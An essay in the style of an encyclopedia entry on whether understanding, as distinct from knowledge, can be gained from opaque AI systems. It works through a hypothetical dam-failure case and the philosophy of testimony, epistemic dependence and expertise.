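# Whether understanding can be outsourced to opaque AI systems

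## A correct answer from a system one cannot follow

Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, distinguishes knowing that something is true from understanding why it is true. People have always known things without understanding them, because most of what anyone knows about medicine or history comes from others who worked it out. Artificial intelligence (AI) has created a new case, in which a person can get a correct answer to a hard question from a program without being able to follow how the program reached it or why it is true. Does that person understand anything? Could the program understand the answer for her, as it did the calculation for her?

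In 2026 a slogan popularized the view that understanding cannot be outsourced to AI. On 4 February the X user kache wrote that "you can outsource your thinking but you cannot outsource your understanding". Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, repeated the line on 20 April in a talk in San Francisco, at the gathering of founders and researchers described in Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026). Ten days later Karpathy (2026) shared kache's post in *This is the the quote I've been citing a lot recently*, which drew some 794,000 views within about eight hours. In July Hawk (2026), who interviews executives for a management podcast, made the same point in *Fortune* as a warning to leaders who let AI think for them. The idea predates today's chatbots. In *The Understanding Advantage* (2026) an AI engineer recalls a 2014 business class at Carleton University in which Tony Bailetti taught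 that a firm can outsource tasks and even general thinking, but never understanding.

Karpathy likes the line for a practical reason. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026) contains a summary and transcript of his talk, which a language model prepared and he read for glaring mistakes. One example is MenuGen, a web app he built to turn a photographed restaurant menu into pictures of the dishes. Users signed in with a Google account and bought credits through Stripe, a payment company. The AI agent that wrote the code tried to match purchases to accounts by email address, so a customer who uses different addresses for Google and Stripe may pay and never get her credits. Seeing the problem takes some understanding of how accounts and payments fit together. Karpathy is happy to have forgotten what various programming libraries call the same operation, since the agent remembers, but he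 still wants to understand what the operation does to the data in memory.

The programmer Simon Willison described the same trouble in a February 2026 blog post (Willison, 2026). He had been prompting an AI to write whole new features without reviewing the code, and the features worked surprisingly well. But he no longer had a firm mental model of his own projects, each addition became harder to reason about, and eventually he could not decide with confidence what to do next. This is one man's account of his own side projects, so it doesn't show how common the experience is. It is useful because the problem he describes doesn't depend on the AI making mistakes.

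Skycak disputes the slogan in *You Can Only Outsource The Thinking You've Already Thought*. He argues that understanding is the product of thinking, so a person who gives away the thinking gives away the understanding too. On his view, people can hand over only the mechanical thinking they have already been through themselves. The premise is plausible, and if it is true, kache is right that nobody can outsource understanding. But it does not follow that nobody can outsource new thinking. A program can correctly solve a problem that its user has never considered, and she then has the answer without having done the thinking.

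The slogan itself is also ambiguous. On one reading, nobody can do a person's understanding for her, just as nobody can do her believing for her, which is true but has no special bearing on AI. The reading worth arguing over is stronger. It says that she cannot gain an understanding of something from an AI system. The slogan also makes a claim about value, that people who direct AI systems need understanding and will go wrong without it. The experiences of Karpathy and Willison bear on this claim about value, but do little to settle whether people can gain understanding from an AI system.

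### The dam case

Suppose a hydrologist must warn the towns below an old earth dam if it is likely to fail. She can forecast how much rain will reach the reservoir and how fast, but the behaviour of soil under an embankment is outside her field. She gives an AI system the dam's survey data and asks whether the dam will survive the next flood. The system correctly answers that one section will fail. She could receive this answer in one of four versions.

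1. The bare answer. The system identifies the section that will fail and adds nothing.
2. The named cause. The system adds a phrase: "seepage under that section".
3. The explanation she cannot follow. The system supplies a full and accurate account of the failure, several hundred pages of equations for water pressure and soil movement in a mathematics she never learned.
4. The explanation she follows. A layer of fine sand runs beneath the section. As the reservoir rises, water pushes through the sand harder and starts to carry grains out on the downstream side. This leaves a small channel, which lengthens back towards the reservoir until the ground above it gives way. She follows each step and could apply the account to another dam.

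The bare answer is enough for her to warn the towns. With the named cause, she can also tell the engineers where to look, but not whether building the dam higher would help. She can have a specialist check the unreadable explanation, which is valuable, but if a mayor asks her why the section will fail, she can say little beyond "seepage". With the explanation she follows, she can work out that a wall sunk through the sand would block the seepage, and that a dam on solid rock would not fail in this way.

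The case depends on two stipulations. The first is that the answer is true in every version, so the versions don't differ in accuracy. The second is that the hydrologist knows little about soils. This matters because a dam engineer who read "seepage under that section" could supply the details about the sand, the grains and the channel from memory, and for her the named cause might be as good as the long explanation.

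An AI system is opaque to a user when she cannot follow the steps that led from her question to its answer. Secrecy or a lack of training can make a system opaque, but a large neural network is hard to follow even for its builders. It computes its output through billions of numerical operations, and a person can inspect any of them without learning why the network produced that output. The system stays opaque in all four versions of the dam case. When the hydrologist follows the story about sand and water, she is following an account of the dam, which need not match the computation that produced the answer.

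### Knowledge, testimony and understanding

Someone who opens her eyes and sees rain knows that it is raining. On the traditional analysis, she knows this because she believes it, it is true, and she has good grounds for believing it. Most philosophers now add a condition to rule out beliefs that are true only by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) uses the rain example to show how little knowledge can require. A person can know without effort that it is raining, and have no idea why, what rain consists of, or when it will stop.

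People can learn a great deal without looking for themselves, because others tell them. Philosophers call this testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives everyday examples, such as a friend who says he has a new puppy or a passer-by who points a traveller to her hotel in a foreign city. If a machine can give testimony, the hydrologist who has only the system's answer is in much the same position as the traveller, since each must decide whether to rely on what she was told.

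Understanding why something happened requires more than knowing that it happened. If faulty wiring burned down a house, a neighbour who blames an arsonist knows that the house burned down but does not understand why, however sure he feels and however coherent his story is. In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Grimm uses the examples of an eclipse and a spilled coffee to ask what a person gains when she already knows that an event happened and comes to understand why. A prominent answer, with roots in Aristotle, is that she gains knowledge of the cause. If that is right, the phrase "seepage under that section" might be enough for understanding. Many philosophers think it is not, because the person must also grasp how the cause brings about the effect, and they disagree over what grasping is.

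People also say that they understand a whole subject, such as the American Civil War, quantum mechanics, or how type 2 diabetes works. Philosophers call this objectual understanding, and its object has many interdependent parts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example of a student who memorizes facts from a textbook, and so knows a lot but seems to understand very little. A car mechanic, by contrast, understands how engines work, so she can make sense of an unfamiliar engine and predict how changing one part will affect the others. Objectual understanding comes in degrees and allows for some error, since otherwise one false belief about a minor point would disqualify an expert. The hydrologist understands rivers, but even the explanation she follows gives her only a small part of the engineer's understanding of dams, though she can use that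 part at the next site.

In everyday English, "John understands that he needs to meet Harold at two" usually means only that John knows it. In the same sense, one could say that the hydrologist who has only the answer "understands that" the section will fail, but it would not follow that she grasps the cause.

The distinction between knowledge and understanding is ancient. Plato and Aristotle prized *episteme*, which translators long rendered as "knowledge". From around 1980, scholars such as Myles Burnyeat and Julia Annas argued that "understanding" comes closer, because a person with *episteme* also sees how the truths she holds fit together and, for Aristotle, must grasp a thing's cause. The Greek standard was far higher than ours, since Aristotle had in mind deductions from first principles, which nobody needs to understand why a cup spilled. Modern epistemologists mostly studied single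 items of knowledge, and returned to understanding in earnest only towards the end of the twentieth century. As a result, the theory of what it takes to know something from another's word is older, and its terms more settled, than the theory of what it takes to understand something that way.

### Three questions about one answer

Arguments over the slogan often confuse three questions: whether the hydrologist knows that the section will fail, whether she understands why, and whether the AI system understands the dam.

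Whether the hydrologist knows depends on what entitles a person to take another's word. Reductionists about testimony, who look back to David Hume, require the hearer to have positive reasons for thinking the source reliable, and those reasons cannot themselves rest on testimony. For them, it matters a great deal what she has seen of the system's record. Non-reductionists allow her to believe what she hears unless something counts against it. This permission may not cover machines, however, because Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century philosopher to whom non-reductionists trace their view, defended it on the grounds that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe one another. Extending it to a neural network requires some other support.

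She could hold the same true belief about the dam, on equally good authority, in all four versions, so having that belief doesn't settle whether she understands why the section will fail. Asking her won't settle it either, because, as the philosopher of science Carl Hempel pointed out, a poor explanation can leave a listener with a satisfying sense of having understood. Even the explanation she cannot follow might give her that sense if the equations look impressive enough.

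Whether an AI system understands a dam is a separate question from whether the hydrologist who uses its answer does, though the two are easily confused. A driver can rely on a fuel gauge that understands nothing about fuel, and a teacher who understands diabetes thoroughly can explain it to a class and find that half the students have not followed. Karpathy came close to treating the two questions as one when he said that language models do not fully excel at understanding and that people are therefore still in charge of it. Stephanie Zhan, the Sequoia partner who interviewed him, ended the session by looking forward to a return visit in a couple of years, to see whether the systems would "take care of understanding as well". If they do, the hydrologist with the bare answer will have it from something that understands dams, just as she would if a dam engineer had phoned her with a single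 sentence, but how much she understands about the dam will still be an open question.

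## Grasping, and what it takes to understand why something is so

If understanding why something happened requires grasping how its cause brought it about, we need to know what the metaphor of "grasping" means. Until we do, we can't say whether a hydrologist who has read "seepage under that section" has grasped anything. Linda Zagzebski, Stephen Grimm and Alison Hills have each proposed an answer, while Paulina Sliwa doubts that grasping involves anything beyond ordinary knowledge.

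### Seeing connections

Zagzebski describes understanding as a way of seeing how pieces of information hang together. She concludes that nobody can understand something without being aware that they do, because a person could hardly see a connection hidden from their own mind. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, replies with the example of a refrigerator. Its owner finds it dark and warm inside, notices that it is unplugged, and takes herself to understand why it stopped working. But it may have stopped because of a short circuit, after which somebody pulled the plug for fear of fire. Her explanation would then be wrong, though it would hang together equally well. Experiments are needed to settle whether people can usually tell when they understand, but the example shows that to understand why something happened, a person must see a connection that really holds.

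Jonathan Kvanvig holds that a person understands a subject when she grasps the explanatory connections in a body of information whose central claims are true. He has whole subjects in mind, such as how the Comanche came to dominate the southern plains of North America, but the idea also applies to single events. Its weakness, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, is that Kvanvig never develops what grasping a connection amounts to. A mayor relying only on his account could not check the hydrologist's claim to see how seepage and failure fit together.

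### Working out what would be different

By Grimm's test, a person who understands how something works can tell how a change in one part would affect the others, if at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his idea with causal maps, diagrams in which points stand for things that can vary and arrows show what affects what. On a map of the dam, one arrow would run from the height of the reservoir to the pressure of the water in the sand, and another from the pressure to the amount of sand that washes out. For Grimm, someone could memorize this diagram and agree that every arrow is correct without grasping it. Because the map represents how things vary, she grasps it only if she can vary them in her mind, lowering the reservoir and following the consequences from arrow to arrow.

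Grimm thinks this is still knowledge, though not the kind that consists in accepting a true statement. He compares it to knowledge of necessary truths. A pupil may accept on her teacher's word that two times two must be four, but someone who sees that it could not be otherwise has something she lacks. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard objects that people see necessary truths by reason alone, but nobody discovers causes that way. Pritchard is right about the difference, since somebody had to observe that seeping water carries off sand. But a person can learn of a cause by observation and then reason about what would happen without it, so the objection weakens Grimm's comparison but not his test.

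### Hills's six abilities

Hills says the most about what a person who understands can do. In one of her moral examples, someone believes, on a friend's word, that it is right to give money to charity because we owe help to the very needy, but has only a dim idea of how the two are connected. This person lacks what Hills calls cognitive control, meaning that she cannot reason with the connection. She might not see that the same reason supports a famine appeal better than a fund for a wealthy school.

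In 2009 Hills listed six abilities that make up this control. In the list, *p* is the fact to explain and *q* is the reason for it, while *p′* and *q′* are their counterparts in a similar case. To understand why *p*, a person must be able to:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why *p*;
2. explain why *p* in her own words;
3. conclude from *q* that *p*, or that *p* is probable;
4. conclude from *q′* that *p′*, or that *p′* is probable;
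5. give *q* as the explanation when she learns that *p*;
6. give *q′* as the explanation when she learns that *p′*.

Like Grimm's test, the abilities that concern similar cases require a person to reason about circumstances other than the ones she heard about. Hills allows that people can have the abilities to different degrees, and that some cases may require others. On the most straightforward reading, though, anyone who entirely lacks one of the six does not understand why *p*.

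### The house fire

Pritchard's example of a house fire tests these accounts. Faulty wiring has burned down his house, and he understands why. When his young son asks what happened, he tells him, but the boy has no conception of how wiring could start a fire. Pritchard concludes that the boy knows that the house burned down because of faulty wiring, and so knows why it burned down, but does not understand why. In *Knowledge and understanding*, he uses such cases against the view, standard in the philosophy of science, that understanding is knowledge of causes. He proposes instead that understanding is a cognitive achievement.

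Zagzebski, Grimm and Hills can all explain what the boy lacks. He knows about the faulty wiring and the fire but does not see what connects them. He cannot say whether the house would have burned if the electricity had been off. He could not explain the fire to a friend except by repeating his father's words, and frayed cables in another house would not worry him. He does have one of Hills's abilities in a thin form, because he can correctly answer "faulty wiring" when asked why the house burned down.

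Adults can lack understanding in much the same way as the boy. In an example from Grimm, the gauges in a man's 1991 Volkswagen are dead, and a mechanic tells him that the cause is a bad ignition switch. The man has excellent reason to believe the mechanic, but he doesn't grasp how a bad switch could have that effect. The hydrologist who was told the cause is in a similar position. She is an intelligent adult with a reliable informant, but she doesn't know how the cause produced the effect.

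### Understanding as more knowledge

Sliwa thinks these examples show less than they seem to. In *Understanding and Knowing* (2015), she holds that nobody understands why something happened without knowing why it happened, and that anyone who knows why also understands why, at least to some extent.

The first claim conflicts with a common opinion about luck. Suppose the hydrologist had ten programs to choose from, nine of which would have given her a plausible but false account of the dam. She happened to open the good one and followed its explanation. Kvanvig would say that she understands why the section will fail, even though she got her beliefs too luckily for them to count as knowledge. He says this of a reader who picks the only accurate history of the Comanche from a shelf of bad ones. Sliwa points out that it sounds odd to say someone understands why a treatment works but does not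 know why it works. She also thinks this sort of luck is ordinary and harmless. A detective may notice the decisive clue only because a spider walked across it, and she still knows who committed the murder. By the same reasoning, the hydrologist both knows and understands why the section will fail.

Grimm agrees that knowledge and understanding go together, but he thinks that some kinds of luck rule out both. A blacksmith amuses himself by heating his anvil until a chestnut on it bursts, and grazing the nut with his hammer at that moment. One day he forgets to heat the anvil, and the hammer smashes the chestnut. Becky, who has just walked in, concludes that the blow broke it. She is right, but on any other day she would have concluded the same and been wrong. Grimm denies that she understands why the chestnut broke, for the same reason that he would deny that she knows why. One can accept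 both this verdict and the one about the hydrologist, because the hydrologist was lucky in which program she opened, while Becky was lucky in what happened in front of her.

Pritchard's house fire example challenges Sliwa's second claim. His argument assumes that because father and son both know that faulty wiring caused the fire, they know the same things about why the house burned down. Sliwa denies this. The father already knew that cables can fray, that bad connections can overheat or throw sparks, and that people burn down houses for the insurance or fall asleep holding cigarettes. When he learns that the cause was faulty wiring, he can rule out arson and a cigarette, and is left wondering which cable it was. His son may be able to rule out arson but not, for example, an exploding television. So the father knows more about why the house burned down. On Sliwa's view, better understanding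 is simply more knowledge of this kind, and requires no special mental act of grasping.

It follows that if the boy knows why the house burned down, he also understands why, a little, and Sliwa accepts this. She thinks that the more firmly we insist that he understands nothing, the harder it becomes to say that he knows the cause. If he has no idea what faulty wiring is, he knows only that something grown-ups call "faulty wiring" caused the fire. She offers two possible explanations for why people can say that John knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why. They may mean only that John knows a certain sentence is true, or the contrast between the two words may lead them to expect more of someone who "understands".

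Allan Hazlett has doubts about the house fire example too. In *Understanding and Testimony*, he says that philosophers reach their verdict by mixing two methods. They rely on intuition when they say that the person in the story does not understand why the fire happened, but when they say that he knows why, they rely on the theory that to know why something happened is to know that it happened because of something else. Hazlett adds that the person could quite naturally say that he knows what the cause was but doesn't really know why the fire happened. Hills thinks that most people find it natural to say that someone knows why but does not understand why, and Hazlett would like to see that claim tested. He is more a sceptic about the distinction between knowing why and understanding why than a defender of Sliwa's theory. In *Testimony, Understanding, and Art Criticism*, he grants for the sake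 of argument that understanding why something is so is not knowledge of any set of truths.

If Sliwa is right, Hills's abilities may follow from understanding rather than constitute it. On this view, the father can say that the house would have survived with the power off because he knows that the current heated the cable, and his correct answer is evidence that he understands. Christoph Kelp has an example that supports this. He imagines a being that knows everything, including which truths follow from which, but never draws an inference or makes a prediction. If it understands everything, then understanding cannot consist in the use of such abilities. The example will not persuade Hills's supporters, because they can deny that such a being understands anything.

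Emily Sullivan's objection is more modest. She grants that understanding involves abilities but argues that ordinary knowledge does too. A driver who knows that the traffic light is red must be able to tell red from green, and nobody concludes that knowing the colour of a light is a special state of mind. One reply is that the driver only uses an ability she already had, whereas someone who comes to understand why a dam will fail gains a new one.

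Hills herself denies that her abilities amount to extra items of knowledge. Suppose that the AI system sends the hydrologist the named cause along with a hundred true statements about what would happen to the dam in other circumstances, and she memorizes them all. She can now answer a hundred questions of the kind that Grimm would ask, but not a hundred-and-first. Hills can say that the hydrologist has learned many facts without gaining control of the connection between them. Sliwa can say that the hydrologist still does not know how the water brings the section down. Both replies are reasonable, but the example is a problem for anyone who measures understanding by counting facts, and Sliwa leaves open how to measure amounts of knowledge.

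### The four versions of the dam case

The table lists a question for the hydrologist under each of Hills's abilities. Her knowledge of water and her ignorance of soils are the same in every column. The only thing she can use from the explanation she cannot follow is the word "seepage".

| Ability | Test question | Bare answer | Named cause | Explanation she cannot follow | Explanation she follows |
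|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow an explanation | An engineer describes the sand and the channel in plain words. Does she follow? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explain in her own words | How will the section fail? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Infer the outcome from the cause | Water is seeping under the section. What will happen? | A guess | It will fail, by rote | It will fail, by rote | It will fail, and she can say in what stages |
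| Infer the outcome in a similar case | What if the reservoir were three metres lower? | A guess | Partly: less water would seep, but she cannot say whether that matters | Partly, as for the named cause | Yes: weaker flow would move fewer grains, perhaps none |
| Give the cause | Why will this section fail? | No | "Seepage" | "Seepage" | Yes |
| Give the cause in a similar case | A dam on clay stood through the same flood. Why? | No | Partly: clay lets less water through | Partly, as for the named cause | Yes: little water gets through, and there is no loose sand to carry off |
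| **Does she understand why, on Hills's account?** | | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Does she understand why, if that is the same as knowing why?** | | No | A little | A little | Yes, much better |

In every column, she passes the test of following an explanation, because she could follow a plain account of the sand whether or not anyone has given her one. That ability shows that she is ready to understand the failure, and she has it even when she is given only the bare answer.

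No position in this debate implies that the bare answer is enough for her to understand why the section will fail. She has learned that it will fail, but not what will cause the failure or how the cause will lead to it. If she has some idea of the cause, such as that a flood puts a dam under strain, she had it before she asked.

The philosophers disagree about how much the hydrologist understands when she is told the cause. On a strict reading of Hills, she does not understand why the section will fail, since she cannot explain in her own words how seepage brings it down. On Sliwa's view she understands a little. From the word "seepage" she can tell that the water will not simply spill over the top and wash the dam away, but not whether the soil will soften and slide or the water will carry it off. She is also better placed than the boy in Pritchard's story, because she knows what seepage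 is and how it varies with the height of the water. Her partial successes in the table come from this knowledge of water, which the system did not supply. Sliwa would expect this, since she holds that what people learn from a message depends heavily on what they already know.

On both accounts, the several hundred pages of equations give the hydrologist little understanding. They contain an answer to the question about the lower reservoir, probably a more exact one than she could work out from the story about sand, but she can't extract it. She may have good reason to believe that every sentence in the document is true. Sliwa's distinction between knowing that a sentence is true and knowing what it describes explains why this doesn't help. If Sliwa had said that each true sentence a person accepts adds to her understanding, the unreadable explanation would have counted as giving the hydrologist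 far more understanding than the named cause.

### Degrees of understanding

People commonly say that one person understands inflation or diabetes better than another, and both Hills and Sliwa can make sense of this. For Hills, a person can have more or less of each ability, and for Sliwa, she can know more or less about the matter. On either view, deciding whether someone understands requires deciding how much is enough, and the answer seems to vary with the occasion. Daniel Wilkenfeld imagines a student who understands the material by the standards of an introductory history class. He thinks that if she were in a room with a panel of experts, it would no longer be right to say that she understands it. J. Adam Carter replies that the experts' presence is a reason to credit her with less understanding, not a reason to stop saying that she understands.

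The hydrologist who follows the explanation is in the student's position. A mayor would rightly say that she understands why the section will fail. Dam engineers at an inquiry would ask her whether lowering the reservoir by three metres would save the section, and she could say only that it would help. The engineers might conclude that she doesn't really understand the failure, even though they agree with the mayor about what the hydrologist can do.

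Part of the disagreement over the named cause is also about how much knowledge understanding requires. In *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding* (2019), Palmira describes Sliwa's view as the claim that a person understands why something is so when she has enough knowledge of why it is so. Palmira rejects this view, arguing that it leads to an infinite regress. Someone who holds it could require more than a single word, and so agree with Hills that the named cause falls short. They would still disagree about what the hydrologist needs next. If understanding is knowledge, the system should tell her more about the dam. If it consists of abilities, more facts will help only if she comes to reason with them, and she may do better with a problem to solve. The bare answer is not enough for understanding why, however low the standard.

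Because understanding comes in degrees, it is also hard to say when it begins. Suppose the hydrologist is told the cause and starts asking questions. She asks what the seepage does to the ground, why the sand moves at one height of the reservoir and not at another, and why the channel lengthens towards the reservoir. Each reply lets her deal with some case she couldn't before, and eventually she has the whole explanation and follows it. Hills would say that she did not understand at the start why the section would fail, and nobody would deny that she does by the end, but there need not be any one reply that made the difference.

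## Epistemic dependence on experts and on AI

The hydrologist can come to understand the failure if she keeps asking questions and can follow the replies. Most people who consult an expert stop sooner and act on the answer. Philosophers call a person epistemically dependent when her belief relies on reasons that someone else has and she does not. Much of the discussion goes back to John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985).

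### Hardwig's argument

Hardwig begins with beliefs he holds without having evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

1. People hold many beliefs for which only others have the evidence. Often they could not gather that evidence, judge its merits or even understand it.
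2. A person can nonetheless have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim.
3. This is enough to make her belief in the claim rational. Otherwise most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and the more a society found out, the less rational its members would become.
4. Where experts exist, a layperson who insists on judging for herself will usually end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, so it is more rational to defer.
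5. Scientists and scholars depend on one another in the same way, so much of what we call knowledge rests on appeals to authority.
6. Therefore either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or no individual knows such things and only the community does.

The layperson's reason for her belief is odd because it concerns the expert, not the subject. If the hydrologist learns that a dam engineer has studied the section and expects it to fail, she has grounds for thinking that the engineer knows what he is talking about. But Hardwig says the case for failure is no stronger than it was before she heard of him. If the engineer was only repeating a colleague, who was repeating another, the chain must end with somebody who has the evidence. Hardwig thinks it is a mistake to call the engineer's opinion evidence too, but he needs readers who disagree to grant only that the layperson's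 reasons depend on the expert's.

Hardwig's advice to defer to experts is strict. He regards Kant's call to think for oneself as a romantic ideal that leads to worse beliefs when anyone applies it to everything. In his view, a patient should not diagnose herself, even after reading up on her symptoms. She may raise an objection, but only someone with medical training can tell whether it is good, and she may have to accept that it fails even though it still seems good to her. She can refuse to defer if she has reason to think the doctor is lying, has a stake in the outcome or is covering for colleagues. If the best experts disagree, she should suspend judgement or admit that she is choosing a side on nonrational grounds.

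To show that scientists are in the same position, Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. William Bugg, one of the 99, had told him how they did the experiment. The team spent about 50 person-years making and improving equipment, and then about 50 physicists spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different regions looked through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 that involved charmed particles, which are short-lived. No one person could have done all this, and many of the authors would not know how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none of them could make the changes to theory that the result might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither theorists nor experimentalists could have built the equipment.

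Suppose that the paper's result is true and that the team did its work well. If a physicist on the team knows the result, she knows it without having most of the evidence. Hardwig finds this paradoxical, and he gives a sharper case in which an eminent physicist tells him that a quark is a fundamental particle. He can check the physicist's credentials, but he has no notion of what a quark is, so he would know something that he doesn't understand. If that seems unacceptable, he suggests, we can say that only the community of physicists knows the result. This preserves the old idea that whoever knows something must understand it and have the evidence, but it means that the knower is not always a person. Hardwig thinks that this may be the easier conclusion to accept, though he leaves the choice to his readers.

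In 1991 Hardwig returned to the question of what holds such a community together, and *Believing on Trust* (Kappel 2014) examines his answer. Hardwig defends the principle that if A knows that B knows something, A knows it too. Kappel points out that this is hardly controversial, since nobody can know a falsehood and A can therefore infer that the thing is true. The hard part is for A to know that B knows it. In a large collaboration, a scientist usually lacks sufficient evidence that a colleague in another specialty has done the work properly. Hardwig concluded that scientists have to trust one another's character as well as their skill, relying on colleagues to be truthful, competent and conscientious. He doubted that self-interest would make them so, because scientists too rarely detect cheating and too seldom deal with the same people again.

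### When deferring pays

A simple calculation supports Hardwig's advice to defer. Suppose the hydrologist faces a thousand yes-or-no questions, each about whether a section of some dam will survive a flood. The AI system is right about 97% of them and her own judgement is right about 70%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that she is as likely to be wrong on the questions the system gets wrong as on those it gets right. On average, she and the system would disagree on 312 questions, and the system would be right on 291 of those.

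| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is right | 679 | 21 | 700 |
| She is wrong | 291 | 9 | 300 |
| Total | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

On a yes-or-no question, she and the AI disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. That happens 312 times, and the AI is right in 291 of those cases, or about 93%. She gets 700 answers right if she always sides with herself and 970 if she always defers. Her own opinion still has some use, because when the two agree, their answer is right almost 99% of the time. A disagreement should therefore make her somewhat less confident in the AI's answer, but not nearly enough to overrule it.

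The assumption of independent errors matters little here. If she were right on all 30 of the questions that the AI gets wrong, the AI would still be right in 300 of their 330 disagreements, or 91%. If she were wrong on all 30, it would be right in every disagreement. It matters much more whether the 97% applies to her question. Suppose that the system has mostly seen concrete dams, and that on old earth dams it is right only 60% of the time while she is still right 70% of the time. With independent errors, it would then be right in only 39% of their disagreements about earth dams, so she should trust her own judgement there, though the system's overall average could easily hide this.

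The calculation uses no facts about sand, water or soil, so it would give the same result if the questions were about tumours or jury verdicts. If the mayor asks why the hydrologist now expects the section to fail, she can answer that the system disagreed with her and is right in 93% of such cases. That is a good reason to believe the section will fail, but it does not explain why it will.

### Choosing whom to believe

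To use the calculation, the hydrologist needs to know roughly how accurate the system is. Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) is about how a novice could find out such a thing. Goldman takes Hardwig to hold that a layperson's trust is necessarily blind, which would suggest that she cannot be rationally justified in it. He replies that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have reasons of her own for thinking that the expert's are good. This is close to what Hardwig said in 1985, and the real disagreement is about how much a novice can discover. Hardwig thought that she could check an expert only by relying on other experts. Goldman thinks that she can sometimes do better. He lists five kinds of evidence that might help her choose between two experts who contradict each other:

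- the arguments that each expert gives;
- the agreement of other experts;
- appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise, including formal credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their past track records.

People now face the same choice among AI systems. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Ian Bell calls systems consulted in this way "pseudoexperts" and asks how people should decide which to rely on. Some of Goldman's kinds of evidence apply to these systems better than others.

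The hydrologist cannot assess several hundred pages of equations directly, so arguments do not help much. Goldman allows that a novice might judge experts indirectly, from how their debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point her rival makes and the rival never rebuts hers, that is some sign of greater expertise. Quick and smooth replies are a weaker sign, since a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give them without knowing more. They are weaker still from a language model, which writes fluently whether or not its answer is right.

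Agreement among experts adds evidence only if their opinions are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with the ratio of an opinion's probability if the claim is true to its probability if the claim is false. For a system that is right 97% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, the ratio is 97 to 3, or about 32. If the hydrologist began with even odds, one such answer would bring her to 97%. A second, fully independent system with the same accuracy would multiply the odds by 32 again, bringing her to about 99.9%. But if the second system is a copy of the first, it will agree whether the first is right or wrong, so its answer adds no evidence. The same holds if the second system repeats the first's answer only 80% of the time, provided that it is equally likely to do so when the first is wrong as when it is right. So when two AI systems agree about the dam, she needs to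 know whether they learned from the same records, because the same gap may have misled both.

Appraisals by others can help. A dam engineer, for example, could test the system on cases that the hydrologist cannot judge. The hydrologist should then ask who paid for the test. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI system has no financial interest of its own, but the company that sells it does, and that company may have produced the accuracy figure.

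Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence for judging experts. A novice can sometimes score an expert's answers without expertise, because a question that only experts can answer today may be easy for anybody later. In 2001 few people could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there that day will know. In the same way, anyone can see whether a dam survived a flood, so the hydrologist could check the system's predictions against the results without knowing anything about soils or taking another expert's word. This works for machines as well as it does for people, and in one respect better, because a system can answer thousands of questions about past floods in an afternoon.

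### From experts to machines

If a good record is enough to justify relying on a human expert, it may seem enough for a machine too. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, takes the division of labour between experts and laypeople as a blueprint for the ethical use of some opaque AI. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, sees a difficulty in treating AI like a human expert. Most social epistemologists agree with Hardwig that scientists who depend on each other must trust each other, not merely rely on each other. People can trust in this sense only someone they can hold accountable. Physicists who cannot follow a colleague's work can trust the colleague, who does. But if nobody can follow how a neural network reaches its outputs, there is nobody to trust on that point.

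In *Of opaque oracles*, Jakob Ortmann (2025) answers that opaque AI poses no new problem of this kind. His counterexample is AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. He argues that relying on such a system does not require trusting it, but researchers must have compellingly shown by empirical tests that it is reliable in the context at hand, and the people who did the testing must deserve trust. On this view, Hardwig's point about character still holds, because the hydrologist must believe that the engineers who report the network's accuracy are honest, even though she need not believe this of the network.

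Eamon Duede's *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (2022) questions whether accuracy tests are enough to justify relying on a neural network. Developers test a network on examples it did not see in training, but these usually come from the same source as the training examples. Several networks can do equally well on such a test and then behave very differently in practice. Rare, extreme cases such as large floods are a particular risk, because in many fields they occur more often than a bell curve would suggest and no test set can include them all. Duede argues that because nobody can interpret the network's general rules, nobody can predict where they will fail.

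Duede then asks whether scientists could justify relying on a network as they do with an instrument. Some instruments exploit a physical process. A charged particle that enters a Geiger counter, for example, reliably sets off an electrical discharge under the right conditions. Astronomers in the seventeenth century relied on telescopes even without knowing how lenses magnify. A network's output is a mathematical function of its input, and no such causal process links it to the thing it describes. Other instruments, such as computer simulations, carry out a procedure. Scientists can justify relying on these because they know the principles behind the procedure and when those principles apply, but they do not know this about a trained network.

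Duede argues that relying on a network is also unlike relying on an expert. A physicist who cannot follow a mathematician's proof may accept the theorem because the mathematician is well regarded and reviewers have checked the proof. This is legitimate because the proof exists and somebody can evaluate it. Even if we grant that a network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can evaluate them. Some techniques estimate how a network's output would change if the input were slightly different, but people do not learn an expert's reasons by guessing at them from her answers to other questions. Duede still believes that scientists can be justified in relying on these systems, but he concludes that the justification is of a new kind, which philosophers have yet to work out.

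Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine went further in 2024, arguing that an AI system cannot be a genuine expert, however accurate it is, because it lacks the relation to understanding that expertise requires. If they are right, Hardwig's formula does not fit the hydrologist's case, because there is no expert whom she could have good reasons to believe has good reasons.

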